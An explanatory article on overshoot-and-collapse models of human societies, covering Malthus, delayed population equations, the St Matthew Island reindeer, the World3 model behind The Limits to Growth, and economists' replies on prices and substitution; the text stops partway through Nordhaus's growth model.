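# Overshoot and collapse models of human societies: The Limits to Growth and whether collapse can be predicted

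## What overshoot and collapse mean

Overshoot and collapse models describe how a population or an economy can grow past what its environment can support and then fall. The idea goes back to the English clergyman and economist Thomas Robert Malthus at the end of the eighteenth century. It reached a mass readership in 1972, when Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues published *The Limits to Growth*. They wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for the Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, industrialists and civil servants, and based it on World3, a computer model of the world. Most economists replied that prices and new technology push limits back. Some historians and social theorists argue that societies fail from internal causes, regardless of their resources.

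Carrying capacity is the population that an environment can support indefinitely at a given level of consumption. Overshoot means going past a limit because the signal to stop arrives or takes effect too late. Collapse means a fast, large and lasting fall in population, output or social organisation. Malthus and the ecologists wrote about population, so in their arguments a collapse is a fall in its size.

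### Malthus's two ratios

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus compared how fast population and food supply could grow. The population of the United States, where food was plentiful and people married young, had doubled in twenty-five years, and he took that as the rate for an unchecked population. He assumed, very generously in his view, that Britain could double its harvest in the first twenty-five years and then add the same amount again every twenty-five years. Britain's population of seven million would become 14 million, then 28, 56 and, after a century, 112 million. The harvests would feed 14, 21, 28 and 35 million, leaving 77 million people without food at the end of the century.

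This sum works more like a proof by contradiction than a forecast of mass starvation. People without food do not live to join the 112 million, so the 112 million can never exist, and something must hold numbers down all the time. Either people put off marriage because they fear they cannot support a family (which in Malthus's view usually led to vice), or misery limits their numbers. The demographer Keyfitz (1991), in *From Malthus to Sustainable Growth*, complained that critics keep attributing to Malthus the claim that population will outgrow its food, which Malthus would have called self-contradictory. Malthus actually claimed that population always presses against the food supply and that the pressure keeps the poor poor. He gave no date, and he set no ceiling because his argument lets the harvest grow forever.

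Malthus did expect some fluctuation. Suppose food comfortably supports seven million people and the population rises to eight million. Wages fall, bread gets more expensive, and the poor stop marrying. But cheap labour also encourages farmers to plough new land and manure the old. Once the food supply catches up, labourers are tolerably comfortable and start marrying again. Malthus thought historians had missed these swings because they wrote only about the upper classes.

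Keyfitz thought the later editions were better because Malthus gave much more room in them to human foresight. He thought Malthus's real failure was over crop yields. Malthus assumed that food production depends on how much good land there is, and he foresaw neither synthetic fertiliser nor high-yielding wheat and rice. Few agricultural experts foresaw them in the 1930s either.

A population can temporarily exceed its carrying capacity, the number its environment can support indefinitely. If a herd eats the roots of the grass as well as the year's growth, the pasture can feed more animals for a few seasons than it can sustain. In *Overshoot* (1980), the sociologist William Catton argued that coal and oil, which hold energy stored over geological time, had similarly allowed the human population to grow beyond what the planet could support permanently.

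### Exponential growth against a fixed stock

Malthus's geometrical ratio is exponential growth, in which a quantity rises by a constant percentage of itself in each period. Dividing 70 by that percentage gives the approximate doubling time. Meadows and colleagues gave a growth rate of 2.1% a year for world population in 1970, which means a doubling in 33 years, and 7% a year for world industrial production in the mid-1960s, which means a doubling in ten. They used a French children's riddle to show how quickly exponential growth can reach a limit. A lily that doubles in size every day and will cover its pond in 30 days covers half the pond on the 29th day.

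A mineral reserve can stand in for the pond. Let *s* be the number of years the known reserve would last at today's rate of use. If use grows at a rate *r*, then the amount used after *t* years, measured in units of today's annual use, is (e^(rt) − 1)/r. Setting that equal to *s* and solving for *t* gives

t = ln(1 + rs)/r

which Meadows and colleagues called the exponential reserve index. Their worked example was chromium, which they chose because it had one of the longest lifetimes in their table. The world had about 775 million tons in known reserves and mined 1.85 million tons a year, so *s* is about 420 years. Use was growing at 2.6% a year. Then *rs* is 10.9, the logarithm of 11.9 is 2.48, and dividing by 0.026 gives 95 years. If miners eventually find five times as much ore, *s* rises to 2,100 years and *t* only to 154.

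The logarithm in the formula causes this. Once *rs* is large, doubling the reserve adds only about one more doubling time of consumption, some 27 years at 2.6% growth, whatever the reserve's original size. Slower growth helps far more. At 1%, the original chromium reserve lasts 165 years, longer than a reserve five times as large lasts at 2.6%.

All of this holds only if use keeps growing at the same rate until the ore runs out, which nobody expects, because a metal's price rises as it becomes scarce. Meadows and colleagues knew this, although many later readers took their table as a forecast of when each resource would run out. They followed the formula with a simulation by their colleague William Behrens, in which extraction costs rise, mining technology improves and buyers switch to other materials. In that simulation, chromium use rises, peaks and then falls. Mining stops after 125 years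 with about 5% of the ore still in the ground, and by then other materials have replaced chromium in 60% of its original uses. If the reserve is doubled, mining lasts 145 years.

### Levelling off or swinging past

Growing use of a finite stock must eventually stop growing, but it may or may not stop gently. Meadows and colleagues studied this question with system dynamics, a method that the engineer Jay Forrester pioneered at MIT. A stock is something that accumulates, such as people or the money in a bank account, and a flow adds to it or drains it, as births and deaths do. A feedback loop is a chain of causes that returns to its starting point. In a positive loop, a change reinforces itself. For example, a larger population has more children, who grow up and have children of their own. In a negative loop, a change triggers its own correction, as when a thermostat turns on the heating in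 a cold room.

Delays make negative feedback loops overshoot. Meadows and colleagues reported a calculation of what would happen if the world began cutting its use of the insecticide DDT in 1970 and stopped using it entirely in 2000. The amount of DDT in fish would keep rising for eleven years after the cuts began and would not fall back to its 1970 level until 1995.

Population models show the effect of delay with less machinery. In the 1830s the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed the logistic equation,

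dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where *N* is the population, *r* its growth rate when there is plenty of room, and *K* the carrying capacity. The bracket shrinks as *N* approaches *K*, so growth fades out and a population that starts below *K* never passes it. In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson objected that real brakes act late. In the water flea *Daphnia*, the size of a brood depends on how much food there was when the eggs formed, and by the time they hatch the water may already be full. Hutchinson therefore let the brake respond to the population as it stood a time *τ* earlier:

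dN/dt = rN(1 − N(t−τ)/K)

Now the population can overshoot, depending on the product *rτ*. Close to *K*, the gap *x* between *N* and *K* approximately obeys dx/dt = −r·x(t−τ). In a smooth approach, the gap would shrink as e^(−at) for some positive number *a*, and substituting this in gives aτ·e^(−aτ) = rτ. The left-hand side has a maximum of 1/e, about 0.37, when aτ = 1. If *rτ* is larger than 1/e, no such *a* exists and the population swings past *K*. Ruan (2006), in *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics*, gives a second threshold at π/2, about 1.57. The swings die out if *rτ* is below it and settle into a permanent cycle if *rτ* is above it. Plots in Bertram's *Delay-Differential Equations* show both cases, with fading swings at *rτ* = 1 and endless ones at *rτ* = 2.

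A population that grows at 1% a year with a delay of 20 years has an *rτ* of 0.2 and levels off. At 2% and 30 years, *rτ* is 0.6 and the population overshoots. In a numerical solution that starts from a small population, the first peak is only about 3% above *K*, and the dip that follows is smaller still. At 2% growth, the delay would have to exceed 78 years to produce permanent cycles.

The equation is crude, and the biological evidence for it is mixed. The entomologist A. J. Nicholson kept Australian sheep blowflies for nearly two years and watched their numbers rise and fall every 35 to 40 days. Ruan reports that the delayed logistic reproduces this cycle only with a delay of about 9 days, while the real delay is about 15, and that a model with a separate term for adult deaths gets the delay right. Arino, Wang and Wolkowicz (2006) note that populations that oscillate by themselves also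 seem to be rare in the wild. Hutchinson's explanation was that natural selection eliminates them, because a bad year at the bottom of a cycle can wipe out the species.

### How overshoot becomes collapse: the St Matthew Island reindeer

At human rates of growth, delay alone produces a modest overshoot. For a collapse, *K* has to fall. If a population above its carrying capacity damages whatever feeds it, *K* falls, the excess grows, and the damage speeds up. This is a positive feedback loop, and *K* is now a stock that the population can run down. Meadows and colleagues pointed to deer and goats, which without predators often strip their range until the soil erodes.

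The textbook case comes from St Matthew Island, 128 square miles of tundra in the Bering Sea. In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer there, 24 of them female, and soon afterwards abandoned its station. The biologist David Klein counted the herd on later visits, and Lee (2023) reprinted his 1968 paper in *Note to File*. Klein found 1,350 reindeer in 1957, heavier than those in any domestic herd, and 6,000 in the summer of 1963. By then there were 46.9 reindeer per square mile, while other biologists had advised at most 13 to 18 on that type of range. Klein believed that the lichen the reindeer depended on in winter had once grown 8 to 12 centimetres thick, as it did on neighbouring Hall Island, which had no reindeer. By 1963 it seldom reached one centimetre on the old wintering grounds, and most of what remained was broken fragments.

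In 1966 Klein found 42 animals alive among the skeletons. The marrow cavities of the long bones were empty, a sign of starvation, and the state of the remains suggested that the deaths occurred in the winter of 1963–64. The survivors included no calves, and the one male was probably infertile. The University of Alaska's Geophysical Institute reports in *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* that the last animals died over the next decade or so.

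Klein blamed a combination of ruined lichen, too many reindeer for the remaining forage, animals already in poor condition, and extreme snow. Published accounts usually leave out the snow. Miller, Barry and Calvert (2005), in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, argued by contrast that weather was the all-important cause. They reworked Klein's counts and found that an apparent drop in calves, from 75 per hundred cows in 1957 to 60 in 1963, came from using the wrong sample for 1957; the ratio was about 60 in both years. The herd was still growing at 28% a year when it crashed. They argued that overgrazing would have caused falling births and a decline over several years, and they listed caribou herds in the Canadian Arctic that, even at very low densities, lost most of their animals in one icy winter.

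They are probably right about the speed of the collapse. On St Paul, another Bering Sea island, an earlier herd took twelve years to dwindle from its 1938 peak to almost nothing. But Klein had already noted that weather alone does not easily explain the collapse. The reindeer then living on St Paul came through the winter of 1963–64 well, and the herd on Nunivak Island suffered losses but no great die-off, although both islands had record snow. No one was on St Matthew to measure the snow or ice there, so how much each cause contributed will remain uncertain. Both sides accept that the herd had destroyed its lichen, and Miller and colleagues agreed that heavy grazing would eventually have checked its growth. The damage had reduced the island's carrying capacity, leaving the 6,000 reindeer with little margin when the bad winter came.

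Not every introduced herd collapses. Klein cited the reindeer on South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, where winters were milder and the herd seemed to have settled at about 4,000. The reindeer on St Matthew had no predators and could not leave the island, so food was almost the only thing that could limit their numbers.

### Three claims that travel together

The first conclusion of *The Limits to Growth* was that, if present trends continued, the world would reach the limits to growth within a hundred years. The most probable result would be "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity". This conclusion combines three claims that need different evidence: that material growth must end, that it will end in collapse, and that it will end around a certain time.

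The claim that material growth must end follows from arithmetic, since the tons of ore dug up or the acres ploughed cannot keep growing by a steady percentage forever on a finite earth. The argument does not directly apply to growth in money or knowledge, and it would also hold if material growth ended gradually.

To expect a collapse, one needs more than finite resources. Delays must also be long relative to the speed of growth, and damage to the carrying capacity must outpace its repair. The reindeer population on St Matthew Island met both conditions. Whether the human economy meets them depends on how people respond.

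Predicting when a collapse will happen requires the size of the limits and future rates of growth, the numbers people know least well. Meadows and colleagues wrote that someone who throws a ball in the air knows it will slow, turn and fall, but not exactly how high it will go or when it will land, and they wanted their model to provide that kind of knowledge. They did still give a rough date, "within the next one hundred years."

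Critics and defenders regularly answer one of these claims with evidence about another. In the delayed logistic, growth levels off smoothly if *rτ* is below 0.37, whatever the carrying capacity *K*. Someone can therefore be badly wrong about how much ore or farmland there is, and so about the date, and still be right about how growth will end, or the reverse.

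## How World3 makes the case for limits

The delayed logistic has one population and one ceiling, while the real world has many of each, and they act on one another. Factories make fertiliser, which helps feed more people, who buy more goods, which use up ore and leave waste. Meadows and colleagues built World3 to find out whether growth in a system like that would level off or overshoot.

### From the Club of Rome to the 1972 book

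The Club of Rome grew out of a meeting of thirty people from ten countries, which the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei convened in Rome in April 1968. Its members saw poverty, pollution, inflation, urban sprawl and the loss of faith in institutions as connected problems, and thought governments failed because they tackled them one at a time. According to the Club's *Commentary* in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), one immediate aim was to learn what limits the world system puts on population and human activity.

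The method came from Jay Forrester. *Computation and the Human Predicament*, by the science writer Brian Hayes (2012), describes how Forrester started out in automatic control, moved to MIT's management school in 1956 and began applying the idea of feedback to business. He explained waves of hiring and layoffs as overshoot by managers who reacted too late or too strongly to changes in sales. In 1970 he attended a Club of Rome meeting, and on the flight home he sketched a model of the world economy and its environment.

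Forrester designed and documented a first version, World1, within three weeks, in time to show it to the Club that July, according to *Major Global Modeling Studies* (1982), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. He published a revised version, World2, in *World Dynamics* (1971). The Club obtained $250,000 from the Volkswagen Foundation for a fuller model, and Forrester's former student Dennis Meadows led the team of seventeen that built it.

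World3 is mostly World2 with more detail. For example, in World2, Forrester put all the world's capital into one stock and tracked the percentage of it that went to farming. Wolfram's *Industrial_Investment*, a guide to a software version of World3, calls tracking the percentage a funny choice, "since percentages don't accumulate". In World3, Meadows's team gave industry and services separate stocks of capital.

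The team finished the model and the popular book in less than two years. It did not publish the equations until 1974, in the technical report *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World*, so the first critics had the conclusions before they had the full model. The Office of Technology Assessment cited one critic who blamed this on pressure from the Club. The book eventually sold ten million copies.

### Twelve stocks and 150 equations

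World3 has five sectors: population, capital, agriculture, nonrenewable resources and persistent pollution. Each is an average for the whole planet. The model has no countries, trade, wars or politics.

Hayes, who translated the program line by line, counted about 150 equations. Twelve of them track stocks: four age groups of people, industrial capital, service capital, farmland, land that farmers could still clear, land under cities and industry, soil fertility, pollution, and the nonrenewable resource. Another 21 describe the flows that fill and drain the stocks. These equations leave the modelers little freedom, because a stock can change only by what flows in and out. For example, the number of people aged 15 to 44 changes only when someone turns 15, turns 45, or dies in between.

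The remaining equations carry information from one part of the model to another, and the modellers had more freedom in choosing them. Many are table functions, which are short lists of values with straight lines drawn between them. The program uses one table to link health spending to life expectancy before 1940 and another from 1940 on. In the first, $20 of health services per person raises life expectancy by 10%, and in the second, by 40%. Hayes counted more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values in all. Meadows and colleagues acknowledged that their knowledge of these relationships ranged from good to almost nonexistent.

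Charles Vanwynsberghe, who rewrote World3 in Python as PyWorld3, notes in *The World3 model revisited in Python* that the 1974 version differs slightly from the one behind the 1972 book, in some numbers and a little of the structure. The table values below are from the 1974 version.

### The two loops that drive growth

The first growth loop is births. World3 calculates annual births by assuming that half of the people aged 15 to 44 are women, multiplying their number by the children each has in a lifetime, and dividing by the 30 years of childbearing age. Desired family size falls as people get richer, from 25% above the norm in a world without industry to 25% below it at an industrial output of $800 a person. Couples also have extra births to make up for the children they expect to lose, about 1.4 births for each child wanted when life expectancy is 30 years and 1.1 when it is 60.

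Deaths depend on life expectancy, which is a base of 28 years multiplied by four factors, one each for food, health services, crowding and pollution. The food factor is zero with no food, 1 at a subsistence diet of 230 kilograms of grain equivalent a year, and 1.2 at twice that. Beyond that, extra food helps very little.

The other growth loop is investment. Factories produce goods, including the machines and buildings used to make more goods. In World3, $3 of industrial capital produces $1 of output a year, and capital wears out after 14 years on average. Consumers take 43% of industrial output. Agriculture and services each take 10% when the supply of food and services matches what people want at their income level, and more when it falls short. The rest is reinvested in industry, which amounts to 37% when supplies match what people want.

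From these numbers one can work out how fast industry grows. Let *s* be the share of output that industry reinvests, *f* the share of industrial capital tied up in extracting resources, *u* the share of capital in use, *k* the capital-output ratio of 3, and *L* the capital's lifetime of 14 years. Then capital grows at the rate

g = s(1 − f)u/k − 1/L

When resources are plentiful, *f* is 5%. If all capital is in use, industry then grows at 0.37 × 0.95/3 − 1/14, or about 4.6% a year, and doubles every 15 years.

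### The loops that hold it back

World3 contains three physical limits, and each works through rising costs before it works through absolute scarcity.

In World3, clearing farmland costs more as less wild land remains: $50 a hectare when all the world's potential farmland is still wild, $1,500 when half is left, and $7,400 when a tenth is left. Farmers can also get more from the land they have, but the gains shrink. The first $40 a year of fertiliser, machinery and other inputs per hectare triples the yield, while at about $1,000 per hectare, another $40 adds only 2%. Heavy farming also wears out the soil, so land that yields nine times its natural harvest lasts only a hundredth as long as land farmed at its natural yield. Cities and factories take more land as the world grows richer.

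The pollution sector covers only long-lived substances that spread around the globe, such as lead, mercury and stable pesticides. Industry and farming release them, and the environment absorbs them more slowly as they build up. The team had almost no data on how these pollutants affect people. They tried several curves, found that the choice barely changed how the model behaved, and settled on one in which ten times the 1970 level of pollution shortens life by 1% and a hundred times shortens it by 80%.

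The effect on soil is much stronger. At ten times the 1970 level, land loses 10% of its fertility each year, and at twenty times, 30%. Farmers restore fertility over some number of years *T*, which depends on how much they spend on looking after the land. If *d* is the yearly loss, fertility settles at

1/(1 + dT)

of its natural level. Farmers who feed people at twice subsistence spend enough to restore the soil in about three years, so at twenty times the 1970 pollution their land keeps about 53% of its fertility. At bare subsistence they cut back on maintenance, recovery takes eight years, and the land keeps 29%. At half of subsistence it keeps 20%. Hungry people therefore let the land run down, which makes them hungrier. This is the same kind of loop that ruined the reindeer's lichen on St Matthew Island, and it means that pollution in World3 kills mostly by way of food.

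World3 combines all nonrenewable resources, including coal, oil and iron, into a single stock. The stock starts in 1900 at a trillion units, where one unit is what the average person used in a year around 1970. In 1970 about 95% of it was left, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use. Use per person follows an S-shaped curve based on steel and copper consumption. It rises steeply as countries industrialise and flattens out at seven times the 1970 average, roughly where the United States already was.

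As the stock shrinks, miners have to work poorer and deeper ores, and extraction takes a larger share of the world's industrial capital. A table of eleven numbers gives that share. It stays at 5% until 60% of the resource is left, then rises to 10% when half is left, 20% at two fifths, 50% at three tenths and 70% at one fifth. Because extraction takes so much capital, the economy can fail before the resource runs out.

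### The standard run, step by step

The standard run is the scenario in which people go on behaving as they did between 1900 and 1970. Later researchers call it business as usual, or BAU. Industrial output in each year is

output = capital × (1 − f) × u/k

Suppose an economy has $300 of industrial capital, all of it in use. When half of the resource is left, the fraction of capital needed to obtain resources, *f*, is 0.1, and output is 300 × 0.9/3, or $90. When 30% is left, *f* is 0.5, and output is $50. Using up another fifth of the original stock cuts output by 44%, although the amount of capital hasn't changed.

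About $21 of every $300 of capital wears out each year. The table below shows what is left after industry reinvests its 37% and replaces what wore out.

| Resource left | Share of capital used for extraction | Output | Reinvested by industry | Growth of capital per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 5% | $95 | $35 | +4.6% |
| 50% | 10% | $90 | $33 | +4.0% |
| 40% | 20% | $80 | $30 | +2.7% |
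| 30% | 50% | $50 | $19 | −1.0% |
| 20% | 70% | $30 | $11 | −3.4% |

Growth stops when *f*, the share of industrial capital used to obtain resources, reaches 42%, which happens when about a third of the resource is left. For most of the run, depletion slows growth only a little. Then, as the remaining stock falls from 40% to 30%, brisk growth turns into decline. This is why the curves in the standard run bend so sharply, and much of that bend comes from one steep step in a table that the modellers estimated.

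In practice industry has less than 37% to reinvest, because food falls short before ore does. In the 1974 version of the run, industrial output per person peaks around 2015 at about $375, and food per person at about 500 kilograms of grain equivalent. According to another table, people at that income want about 660 kilograms, so they have only three quarters of the food they want. Agriculture therefore takes 15% of industrial output instead of 10%, and industry keeps 32% at most. With 30% of the resource left, capital would shrink by 1.8% a year, and the gap would widen as the factories wore out.

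The decline then spreads until both population and output collapse. As industrial output falls, farms get less fertiliser, fewer tractors and less energy, and yields fall back down the steep curve they had climbed. Hospitals and schools lose equipment. Population keeps rising for a while because there are so many young people and families are slow to adjust the number of children they want. It peaks at about seven billion in 2030, about fifteen years after food per person does. Then poor diets and medical care raise the death rate, and population falls. Pollution peaks five years after population, at eleven times its 1970 level, and then falls too.

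World3's curves for 1900 to 1970 broadly match history as the team knew it. This is a modest test, because many of the model's constants came from data for the same decades.

### Why doubling the resources does not help

The standard run may underestimate the supply of nonrenewable resources, so Meadows and colleagues doubled the starting stock and changed nothing else. Growth lasted longer and industrial output peaked higher, but pollution then ended the growth and the population still fell. This scenario later became known as BAU2.

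The chromium formula explains most of this. In the standard run, resource use per person in 2015 is about 2.4 times its 1970 level and the population has nearly doubled, so total use has more than quadrupled, growing about 3.3% a year. If that growth continued, a stock worth 250 years of 1970 consumption would last 67 years. With the doubled stock, about 530 years' worth would be left in 1970, and it would last 88 years, about 21 years longer.

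Those extra years of growth also raise pollution to levels that, in the model, seriously damage soil fertility. Pollution in the standard run already reaches eleven times the 1970 level, at which farmland loses 12% of its fertility a year, and it stops rising only because industry shrinks. With more ore, industry keeps growing and pollution rises abruptly. Food production drops and the death rate jumps.

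The team then added one technology after another, nearly all of them in 1975, to see which would prevent a collapse.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Doubled resources | Pollution |
| Doubled resources, with recycling that cuts the need for new material by three quarters | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output cut by three quarters | Shortage of farmland, then of food |
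| The same, with crop yields doubled as well | Pollution again |
| The same pollution controls, with perfect voluntary birth control instead of higher yields | Food, ten or twenty years later |
| All of these together | Depletion, pollution and food shortage at once |

In the last run, average income nearly reaches the 1970 US level and the population briefly stops growing. Then soil erodes, resources run low and pollution rises again. Researchers who compare World3 with data call the version with technology in every sector "comprehensive technology" (CT).

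Each of these improvements happens only once, so growth eventually cancels it. Cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter offsets two doublings of industry, which take about 30 years at 4.6% growth. Pollution is then back where it was, and industry is still growing. Meadows and colleagues noticed this in the run with doubled yields, where factories cut their pollution per unit to a quarter but then produced four times as much. If they had let pollution per unit fall by a constant percentage every year, the calculation would have been quite different, a point economists pressed hard.

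Another peculiarity of the output equation is that extraction takes a share of all industrial capital, however little ore the economy uses in a given year. A society that recycled three quarters of its metal would slow the depletion, but at any given level of depletion it would still devote the same share of its capital to mining as a society that recycled nothing.

### The run that does not collapse

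If technology only postpones the end, one can try weakening the growth loops themselves. The team did this in stages.

*The Limits to Growth* first held the population constant from 1975, by setting births equal to deaths, and changed nothing else. Society in the model still collapsed. Because the population was no longer growing, income per person rose very quickly, and industry used up the resources. Holding capital constant while the population grew did not prevent collapse either. Holding both constant gave a comfortable, steady world for some decades, until ore became scarce and output slowly declined.

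The stabilised world, or SW, combines the two kinds of change. Population and industrial capital stop growing. Resource use and pollution per unit of output fall to a quarter of their 1970 levels. People spend more of their income on education and health and less on manufactured goods. Society pays for enough food for everyone, even where that is unprofitable, and takes care of its soil. Factories and machines last longer. OpenModelica's *SystemDynamics.WorldDynamics.World3.Scenario 8* describes a later scenario of this kind in which capital lasts 25% longer, which would raise its lifetime from 14 to 17.5 years and cut yearly wear from 7.1% to 5.7%.

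In the first of these runs, the population stays only slightly above its 1970 size. People live nearly 70 years, eat more than twice as much food as in 1970, and have an average income of $1,800, about the European average at the time and half the American one. Meadows and colleagues acknowledged that no one could freeze the world's population overnight. In a gentler run, couples have perfect birth control and want two children on average, and industrial output per person stays near its 1975 level. Because so many people are young in 1975, the population keeps growing for decades and levels off at about six billion. Each person has less than in the first run, but still more than the average person had in 1970.

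When the team introduced the same policies in 2000 instead of 1975, food and resource shortages appeared before 2100. During the 25-year delay, the simulated world used as much of the resource as it did over the full 125 years to 2100 when the policies began in 1975.

*The Limits to Growth* acknowledges that even the stabilised world keeps using up its ore, but its authors thought depletion would be slow enough for technology and industry to adapt. They were therefore relying on substitution in a world that was not growing, although they had refused to count on it to save a growing one.

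### Growth, limits, delays and erosion

The main strength of the team's case is that it does not depend on any one limit. Every run that did not restrain growth ended in collapse, but the cause varied among ore depletion, pollution and farmland shortage. Meadows and colleagues argued that the cause matters less than the combination of features all these runs share.

In World3, population and capital both grow exponentially, and when one limit is removed, growth meets another. The signs of a limit appear slowly. A baby takes about fifteen years to become a parent, some cancer-causing pollutants take up to twenty years to produce symptoms, and a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after family size falls below replacement. World3 passes several of its quantities through such delays, and when Vanwynsberghe included the intermediate steps within them, the model's twelve stocks became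 29. Finally, a society that has passed a limit damages the resources that support it, as when hungry farmers neglect their soil.

*The Limits to Growth* compares society's delayed response to limits with driving. Drivers can cope with the short delay between seeing the road and braking. A blindfolded driver following a passenger's instructions has a much longer delay and can stay safe only by slowing down. Continuing to accelerate, as happens in exponential growth, would end badly. A technology that removes one limit neither slows growth nor shortens the delay.

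The Limits to Growth uses whaling as its historical example. When blue whales ran short, the industry switched to fin whales, then sei whales, then sperm whales, and built bigger and more powerful boats to find the survivors. The smaller species kept the industry going, so crews could go on killing the last large whales whenever they met one. This shows how a growing industry can destroy the resource it depends on. However, whales belonged to nobody and no whaler gained by sparing one, whereas farmland usually has an owner who loses money when the soil is lost.

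The Office of Technology Assessment thought World3's most important conceptual contribution was its feedback, through which solving one problem can worsen another. It also quoted a critic who said the modellers had assumed limits that the world would eventually reach, and had asked only when and how. That seems fair, because nothing in World3 allows technology to raise the limits indefinitely, so no run could have shown growth continuing forever. The runs could show how growth ends given those limits, and whether that depends on which limit the world reaches first.

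### What the authors said the runs were for

Meadows and colleagues were more careful than many of their readers about how to interpret World3's graphs, which they called "indications of the system's behavioral tendencies only". They left off the vertical scales and made the time axis vague so that nobody would read numbers from the curves, and they said the exact timing of events was not meaningful. They also thought each run was valid only until growth stops, and not for the decline that follows, because people in a collapsing world would surely change how they behave and nobody knows how.

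*The Limits to Growth* claimed that World3 was reliable about the type of behaviour. It argued that the pattern of feedback loops determines whether a system levels off, oscillates or collapses, while the numbers mostly determine when. Even rather large changes in the data, it said, do not generally alter the type of behaviour. The whole argument depends on this claim, and other modellers soon tested it by changing the numbers.

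*The Limits to Growth* also defended using such a rough model. It argued that politicians already base their decisions on vague mental models, and that writing the assumptions down lets other people challenge them. Hayes wrote that examining the World3 program more closely had not increased his confidence in its predictions, and pointed out that the team had not statistically analyzed the uncertainty in its inputs. He did not think computing was the wrong tool, though, and compared World3 with climate models, which also add up flows over decades but rest on well-understood physics and far more measurement.

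They were much surer of their hundred-year limit, and wrote that growth "will certainly stop" by then if the present system did not change in any major way. They were this confident because they had chosen optimistic values wherever they were in doubt and had left out wars and epidemics.

### The 1992 and 2004 editions

Meadows and colleagues revisited the model in *Beyond the Limits* (1992) and *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* (2004). Hayes describes the changes to the model as subtle, and the conclusions stayed the same. Their assessment of the world changed most. They wrote that the one major new finding of the 1992 book was that humanity "had already overshot the limits of Earth's support capacity". In 1972 they had asked the world to slow down before it reached a limit. Now they said it had to come back below the limits, and they devoted a chapter to the ozone layer as a case in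 which countries had begun to do that.

They also changed how technology works. In the 1972 runs, it arrives in a single year and has no cost beyond the effects of the change itself. In the later versions, it takes time to spread and uses up capital. Wolfram's guide shows this in the output equation, where the capital-output ratio, previously fixed at 3, becomes the product of three factors that depend on technology. In the growth formula above, raising the ratio to 4 would cut industrial growth from 4.6% to 1.6% a year. At 4.9, industry would stop growing even with plenty of ore left.

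In the later comprehensive technology scenario, people keep pollution, soil loss and depletion under control, and there is no sudden crash. But the cost of these controls builds up until industry can no longer pay for them, and living standards decline late in the century.

The 2004 edition added an index of human welfare and an ecological footprint to the output. The footprint is the amount of land needed to supply people's consumption and absorb their waste. The edition also moved the start of the stabilising policies from 1975 to 2002. In Wolfram's list of scenarios, every scenario after the first starts with more abundant resources than the original run. From then on the authors tested their remedies mostly on a simulated world that would otherwise collapse from pollution, but most people still remembered the standard run, in which ore runs short early.

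## The economists' reply on prices, substitution and technology

World3 has no prices, so rising prices cannot lead anyone in the model to use less ore. Economists regarded this as the model's basic mistake. Behrens's chromium simulation, in which costs rise and buyers switch to substitutes, is closer to how they thought markets work.

### What a higher price does

The price of oil quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. Drivers bought smaller cars, and oil companies developed fields in Alaska and the North Sea that would have lost money at the old price. Seabright, in *Five Tools for Going Forward*, a review of *Beyond the Limits*, cited the savings that followed the oil crisis and the spread of synthetic substitutes for natural products as evidence of how easily scarcity leads to substitution. Ayres, in *On the Practical Limits of Substitution*, doubts that substitution can go on forever,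 but even he thought the economists' point was beautifully illustrated by the history of lighting, in which people moved from torches dipped in animal fat to candles, oil lamps, kerosene, gaslight, incandescent bulbs, fluorescent tubes and LEDs.

Meadows and colleagues did not deny that scarcity raises prices. They thought the warning would come too late, and Seabright compared the economy, as they saw it, to a supertanker that relies on a human lookout instead of radar. Economists answer that owners look ahead. Someone with a copper deposit can sell the ore now and invest the money, or leave it in the ground to sell later. If she expects scarcity to push the price up faster than her money would earn interest, she waits. That takes copper off the market and raises the price today, perhaps decades before the ore runs out. Harold Hotelling worked out this logic in 1931. It holds only if the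 owner has a secure title and a reasonable idea of the future. An owner who fears that the government will seize the mine, or who overestimates how much ore is left, will sell too early.

Julian Simon went further in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), and backed his view with a famous bet on metal prices. He argued that shortages usually leave people better off in the end than if the shortages had never happened, because the solutions remain after the shortages are over. People want copper for what it does, such as carrying electricity or telephone calls, and glass fibre carries calls better. Simon also counted population growth as a long-run benefit, because more people means more who might find solutions.

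Ester Boserup, a Danish economist, had already made a similar case for farming in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965). Malthus thought the food supply determined population size, and Boserup largely reversed this. Where land is plentiful, farmers clear a patch of forest, crop it for a year or two and leave it for twenty. As the population grows, they shorten the fallow, then crop every year, then perhaps two or three times a year, and they take up hoes, ploughs, manure and irrigation. They often know these methods long before adopting them, but avoid them because each meal takes more work. Her argument therefore better explains how a crowded country escapes famine than how a country gets rich.

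The Oxford economist Wilfred Beckerman joked that the world had survived remarkably well without Beckermonium, a mineral named after an ancestor of his who failed to discover it. Seabright concluded from this that running out of a resource cannot leave people worse off than they were before its discovery. This is true of minerals few people need, but it is less reassuring about coal and oil, because the population has grown about eightfold since 1800 while relying on them. Catton made this point in *Overshoot*.

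Few of these critics believed in endless growth. Gordon (1976), of the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, called it incontrovertible that growth had ultimate limits, but called imminent limits "unproven and unprovable". He projected the growth rate of the time forward to 2276 and got an average income of over $9 million a head, which he thought as absurd as the population projections. He expected growth to follow an S-shaped curve, with people's wants changing long before ore ran out. However, he feared a Malthusian trap in South Asia and tropical Africa.

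### Nordhaus's growth model

The most exact version of the economists' case comes from William Nordhaus of Yale, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, reviewed *Beyond the Limits* and asked what an economy needs in order to outrun its limits. He started from an equation for the world's output:

Y = H · L^ω · R^λ · T^γ · K^δ

*Y* is output, *L* labour, *R* the natural resources used in a year, *T* land and *K* capital. *H* is the level of technology, and a higher *H* means more output from the same inputs. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. If every input is paid what it adds to output, the exponent is also that input's share of income. Nordhaus used 0.6 for labour, 0.1 for resources, 0.1 for land and 0.2 for capital. These add up to 1, so doubling all the inputs doubles output.

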